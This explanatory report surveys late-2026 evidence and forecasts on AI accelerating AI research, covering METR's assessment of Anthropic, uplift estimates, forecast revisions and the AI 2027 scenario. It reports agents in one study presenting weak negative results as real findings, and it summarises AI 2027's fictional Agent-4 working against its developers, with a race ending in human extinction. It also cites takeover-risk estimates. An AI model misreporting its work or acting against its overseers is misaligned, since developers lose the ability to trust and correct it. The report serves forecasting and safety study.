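More transparency does not always help, even when firms can respond. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm can never restart after stopping and that only further development creates danger. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If they learn sooner, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

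Trust also matters in this model, because each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, the firms race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race endlessly. In that case, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped becomes a better option than stopping on trust. An immediate stop becomes stable again only when news travels faster still.

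## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Growth and race models rely mostly on assumed inputs because AI companies keep the relevant data private. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine some of its data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the change. This is the most detailed public evidence on the question, though Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind the conclusions.

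### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic lasted just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

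The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a forum commenter who redrew METR's chart, puts the current trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

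Part of the case depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could attribute the whole rise to one unusually strong release, Claude Mythos. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a one-off jump less plausible. A mixture is still possible, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well.

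The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make comparisons with competitors' models misleading.

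METR's overall figure of about two is therefore a judgement based on interviews and unpublished data as well as the index. Most but not all of the team agreed with it, and they would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. They compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow. The figure applies only to "well-specified" tasks, which Chan and Huamani (2026) describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

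### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

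Readers can examine and dispute the index scores, as dprkay did, but they cannot see METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. They also cannot check another important finding, summarised by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Full publication might not have settled either question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it.

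Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence matters. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That check could have supplied a real value for an input that Gan had to assume when modelling a race between labs.

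In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than twofold. Brinsa describes a private version that was less confident. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

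Anthropic has made a factor of two one of its safety thresholds, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters even though it is trivial as a measurement. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra believes it already has.

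### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

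A rival explanation that hardly involves AI assistance comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running series of short posts that began in 2024 and discussed METR's findings when they appeared. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not increase until late 2025, when it rose by a similar factor. Perhaps Anthropic was simply getting the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

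Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this some support. It found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, but a fourth measure showed no acceleration. If the late-arrival explanation is right, a feedback loop did not cause Anthropic's doubling, and there is no reason to expect another doubling soon.

Reasoning training is a good explanation for the acceleration in late 2025, and METR also gives non-AI factors a large role in that period. By October 2026, this explanation has to account for a full year of faster progress, and Anthropic's researchers had much better AI tools by then than at the start. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could now be sustaining it. The public data cannot separate these causes, and METR's reasons for favouring AI as the cause are redacted.

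### Cotra's estimate of labour uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Assuming that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, she estimates that it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

She starts by separating what researchers do from what chips do:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

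A *compute multiplier* is an improvement in algorithms that has the same effect as more chips. Suppose training compute and multipliers each used to provide half of all progress. If progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, the multipliers must supply all of the increase, so they have to improve three times as fast. If they used to provide two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

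Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, and uses a standard formula (Cobb-Douglas) in which the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra compute for experiments, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be about tenfold, but says it could be substantially more or less.

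She uses "uplift" to mean the increase in each person's working speed. A tenfold uplift would be as if every researcher had ten working days for each day that passed outside. Having ten times as many staff would achieve much less, and she doubts that Anthropic could have accelerated this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

Her conclusion is sensitive to both the measured acceleration and the importance of labour. The table below applies her first two steps to several values, assuming that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that multipliers provided half of earlier progress. It leaves out her final adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

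| Measured pace of progress | Labour counts for two thirds | Labour and experiments count equally | Labour counts for one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the earlier pace | 2.1-fold uplift | 2.7-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 1.9 times | 3.8-fold | 6.0-fold | 15-fold |
| 2.8 times | 7.6-fold | 15-fold | 58-fold |

Once ideas have become harder to find, a tenfold uplift is a reasonable reading of the middle row, but METR's own analyses would also allow a twofold or threefold uplift. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* mostly said the main constraint on faster progress was how long experiments take to run, which suggests that the right-hand column is more relevant. In that column, a 1.9-fold acceleration would require AI to make researchers about fifteen times as fast. Anyone who finds that implausible has reason to doubt either the measured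 acceleration or how much of it AI caused.

### What researchers and companies report

Cotra notes that her figure "lines up surprisingly well" with what Anthropic's staff say. Employees voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls in October, and on average they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people had given their answers little thought.

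Anthropic's surveys have drawn criticism before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which cited a staff survey to support its view that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. When Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would mean the company was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast without them. The author thought this very unlikely.

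Counting output avoids some of these problems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebases. Each contributor adds eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a note summarised in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' productivity. Productivity rises less than the amount of code because people write more code when it takes less effort, and much of the extra code is worth less than what they would have written anyway.

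Controlled experiments should be more reliable than polls or code counts, but they have become difficult to run. METR used to randomly assign developers to work with or without AI. In early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down, while newer models appear to speed them up. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the method is now unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task is no longer a good measure of how fast they work.

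In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments.

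The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed without help 46% of the tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, which is writing the software that runs finished models.

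These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and researchers still decide what to study and which results to believe, so the figures do not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Even so, an agent that fails half the time can save a lot of labour if people can quickly tell its successes from its failures.

Anthropic's researchers still do the most important work. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life". Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

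### Tests on open research questions

AI's weakest results come from tests in which it has to do the whole job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access.

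The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions close to those the researchers had taken, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

Both agents also used their time poorly. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them the work was not good enough and raised many of the points the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

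Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's best model by October. But a repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they don't seem to be specific to one model or the software around it.

Agents do much better on problems with a measurable answer. Kirgis and colleagues list earlier tests in which agents beat human experts at optimising small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In those tests the agent only had to raise a score someone else had chosen, and a program could check the result.

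### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which parts of the work AI did. METR measured a company in which people choose the problems and AI helps carry out the research, while Kirgis and colleagues tested AI that had to do both. An agent that can implement any experiment but cannot choose a good one will produce a bad paper alone, but may still be very useful to a researcher with a long list of ideas. Such agents could double a company's pace even if they would fail every open-ended test.

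Benchmarks consist largely of problems whose answers a program can check, and developers can train a model on any such problem. A benchmark index therefore tends to show progress where progress is easiest. METR found in an earlier study that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. If AI has improved more slowly at work that is hard to grade, Anthropic's overall acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

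People answering a productivity poll describe their own daily work. Writing code twelve times faster does not shorten a three-month training run, and researchers who finish an experiment's code by lunchtime may still wait days for chips to run it. The twelvefold poll result and METR's doubling could therefore both be accurate, but Cotra's reasoning shows only that they are compatible, and both could be too high.

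None of these measures captures how well AI decides what to work on, which may matter most for full automation. Kirgis and colleagues come closest, but their method needs unpublished papers and days of experts' time, so nobody can use it to track every new model. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but the best models now solve so much of them that they reveal less about each new model. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic was less confident in its "low" rating for automated research because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

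### From one year's acceleration to a whole takeoff

Anthropic's year of doubled progress is compatible with very different futures. Three hypothetical histories illustrate this, each with two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year.

| What happened during the year | Pace at the end of the year | Progress in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump worth a year of progress, with the old pace before and after | Old pace | 1 year's worth |
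| An immediate doubling of the pace, which then stayed constant | Twice the old pace | 2 years' worth |
| A pace that rose steadily from its old level to three times that level, and keeps rising | Three times the old pace | 4 years' worth |

METR's data on unreleased models count against the first history. With so few models and such uncertain scores, it is much harder to choose between the other two, but a takeoff driven by AI improving itself would look like the third. Cotra's post says that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year", but only if the acceleration compounds. One year of data does not show whether it will, and that depends largely on how fast ideas get harder to find.

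The acceleration also happened before the Automated Coder milestone, from which the AI Futures Project measures takeoff. Anthropic still needs its engineers, so it has not reached that milestone. Faster progress now shortens the time until it does. Takeoff could then be shorter as well, since the times in the growth models scale with the starting pace, though full automation could itself change that pace.

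A measure restricted to well-specified tasks is also little help in predicting when TED-AI will arrive, because TED-AI must excel at work far from AI research. An acceleration at one company doesn't mean that the whole frontier has accelerated equally. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace once, at different times, so the industry is not moving four times as fast as it was.

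A more immediate problem for outside evaluators is how much AI can advance while they work. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and at the pace it found, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five months. Repeating the assessment in 2027 would help show whether the pace has doubled and then held steady, with AECI still rising by about 29 points a year, or has kept increasing, with AECI rising much faster than that. The index may no longer be an adequate measure by then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own survey of public models, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

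## Forecasts of arrival and takeoff, and their track record

Forecasters have to predict dates for milestones without knowing whether a year of faster progress at Anthropic is a brief spurt or the start of an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project forecasts both arrival and takeoff, and changed its forecasts three times in 2026. Its members usually give a *median*, the date by which they think a milestone is as likely as not to have happened.

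### April: the length of tasks

At the start of the year, the group forecast the Automated Coder (AC) by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The forecast depends mainly on the current horizon, how quickly it doubles, and the horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers.

In April the AI Futures Project revised the last two. METR had updated its measurements, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the rapid growth seen since 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one year.

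A simplified calculation shows roughly how much this matters. If the horizon starts at three hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching a horizon of three working years takes 11 doublings, or about five years at 5.5 months each. Reaching one working year takes 9.4 doublings, or just over three years at 4 months each. The group's model also allows doublings to speed up over time. Using that model and their own adjustments to it, Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

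### August: uplift and revenue

Because nobody knows what time horizon an AC needs, the group added two other methods in August. It prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially and extrapolates from there.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028. The table shows what other inputs from the same update would give.

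| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (the low end of a METR experiment) | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The forecast date shifts by about two and a half years depending on whether the forecaster believes the experiment or the survey. Kokotajlo treated the experiment's result as a lower bound on how much AI helps, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

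The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points its models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extended that relationship to its guess at the revenue a company would have when it built an AC.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but might still have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

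According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AC in August was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo thought AC was 90% likely by April 2030, Halstead by 2050 and Lifland by 2070. Lifland chose later dates than the model produced because he had done the same in 2025 and thought it had made his forecast more accurate.

The group also changed its takeoff model to simulate training runs, because better algorithms help only once a company has trained an AI system with them. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecasts. Lifland then shortened his own takeoff forecast because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

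### November: the 1.7-fold speed-up

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts more than anything else that year. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration due to AI was a factor of 1.7. METR's main figures imply the same number. METR put the total acceleration at 1.9, an increase of 0.9, and guessed that AI was responsible for 80% of that increase, or 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to 1.72 times its old level. METR found total accelerations as low as 1.3 and as high as 3 plausible, and the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 for these.

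Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November. His inputs help explain why, since they imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5x by then, whereas Cotra estimated that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress.

The group looked for what had gone wrong in its model and reached no firm conclusion. Part of the error may be in the measurement instead. A forecaster who had good reason to think a result very unlikely, and then sees uncertain evidence for it, should usually settle on an estimate between the original forecast and what the new evidence alone would support.

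Lifland and colleagues instead took METR's estimate as given. They used the existing model, with its range of possible inputs, and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026. The table compares the result with simpler methods for forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace a company's human researchers.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
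|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software-driven intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
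| Filter the simulations | February 2027 |

The filtered result is the earliest and perhaps the least reliable, because it uses only histories that were very unlikely under the model. In the median history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the performance of the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested, which chose poor experiments and misread the results, though those agents used older models. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. When the group also required histories to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because the remaining histories were accelerating less steeply.

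These results led all the November authors to expect SAR in 2027 and to give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The group did not make clear until August that its forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some members were assuming there would be none, so the dates it gave before August are not strictly comparable with later ones.

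The condition also means that the November dates assume a world without effective coordination. The industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want would prevent their forecast from coming true, and nobody could then check whether SAR would otherwise have arrived in 2027. Even so, conditional forecasts are more useful to governments than a single date. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different policies, and the group's August model can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

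### Other forecasts from November 2026

Paul Christiano, who proposed the growth-based definition of slow takeoff in 2018, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. The world economy is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year of his slow takeoff, so if superintelligence arrived that soon and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

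Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more abruptly. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. Besides AI's success in mathematics, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. He also cites the rise in spending on coding agents by the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers, from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. The spending figure is weaker evidence because it measures how much researchers use AI, not how much more they discover.

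Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median arrival date of early 2028 for superintelligence if there is no slowdown. He, Patel and the AI Futures Project all cited METR's report within about a week of its publication, so their agreement partly reflects a shared source.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how quickly they were moving. He now worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

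In *Where I stand on RSI*, Nathan Lambert (2026) is more sceptical of the alarm. He says that the competitive culture of the leading laboratories and San Francisco amplifies every concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. That is a reason to doubt dates for catastrophes, but forecasts of AI's abilities have a different record.

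### How AI 2027's predictions held up

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes off during 2027. The scenario was faster than the group's median forecast even when it was published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028. Other members expected later dates, and readers could think of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

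In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity in the AI 2027 scenario had moved relative to the prediction. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October. The scenario had predicted a valuation of $500 billion in June, so the valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

They found in February 2026 that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. With more data they raised this to about 75% in July, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, but they considered this a worse measure.

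The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. Scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, whereas the scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew almost exactly as fast as the group's 2025 model implied, but only 66% as fast as in a faulty graph the group had published. AI's contribution to research was well behind the forecast, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

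At 65% of the predicted speed, the scenario's takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and research staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates assume that if progress is slower than predicted before takeoff, it will also be slower during takeoff, which cannot be tested with the 2025 data.

In November the same group calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario projects for five months later, so a quantity that had been well behind the scenario was now ahead of it. AI tools did improve in the three months between the two estimates, but such a large reversal in that time suggests that at least one of the estimates was far off.

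### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic: advances they predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

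Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

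The largest error was about when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for solving one on the level of a Millennium Prize problem. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

He traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, which then continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal step from 10% reaches 20%, not 12%.

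Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Respondents to a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and so far they have been right. All these forecasts cover the same short period, so one unexpected trend could explain many of the misses. No forecast of the time from AC to superintelligence can be checked yet, so even an excellent record on benchmarks would be weak evidence of who is right about takeoff.

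### What the forecasters disagree about

Some disagreements are mainly about dates. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and the same definition of AC, but their medians were more than two years apart because they chose different inputs and adjusted the results differently. Medians from large surveys have varied even more. Sarma and colleagues report that in surveys conducted a year apart, researchers' median date moved 13 years earlier for AI that outperforms people at every task and 48 years earlier for the full automation of labour.

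Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about takeoff. Patel (2026) brought them together in late November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives a software-driven intelligence explosion a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. In terms of the growth models, Erdil doubts that the returns to research effort would stay high enough for long enough.

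Their expectations for the economy differ accordingly. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI has automated AI research, its other weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear relatively quickly. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he expects progress to continue in the meantime. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

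METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study that considered takeoff separately from its effects on society. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would become three times as fast. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period ending before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

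The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants supposed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so strong evidence about AI's research ability would remove most of this disagreement. Supposing that AI did well on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, changed little, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

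The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress became three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained.

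Part of the gap concerns diffusion. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it implied AGI, and they thought technical and physical barriers and human intervention would prevent such extreme effects. There were only 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians mean little. AI has not had large economic effects so far, which is consistent with the superforecasters' caution but does not show what would happen after a threefold acceleration.

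## Scenarios that vary speed and cooperation together

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A scenario can include a deliberate slowdown, because its timeline, takeoff and coordination all have to fit together. In a scenario with a six-year takeoff, the writer must explain who makes companies slow down, how each government knows that its rivals have slowed down too, and what happens to the chips made in the meantime.

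Working through a scenario in detail, which the AI Futures Project calls "scenario scrutiny", can reveal where a plan would fail. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the group's work, reports the group's view that most AI policy proposals fall apart when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), a reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, the group explains that while writing its own plan, it often had to choose between ideas it liked because they contradicted each other.

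A scenario cannot establish how likely its events are. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. If a scenario depends on ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, all ten will happen only about 11% of the time. A scenario also cannot prove that cooperation leads to a good outcome, because its writers choose both who cooperates and how the story ends.

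### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In early 2026, OpenBrain's research on algorithms goes 1.5 times as fast with AI as it would without it. By January 2027, a model called Agent-2 can raise that to three times as fast. By the middle of the year, research is going ten times as fast, and OpenBrain then builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

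In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything over the course of 2027. Meanwhile, China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, and the leading Chinese company stays close behind. AI 2027 treats progress up to five times faster or slower as plausible, so the twelve months could be as little as ten weeks or as much as five years.

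The story splits in October 2027, when evidence emerges that Agent-4 is working against its developers. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing to China, and superintelligent AI eventually wipes out humanity.

TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises the slowdown ending, in which the United States centralises its computing power and brings outside overseers and researchers into OpenBrain. The company switches to AI designs whose written reasoning people can read, so they can catch signs of misalignment. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and the United States makes a deal that gives China resources in space.

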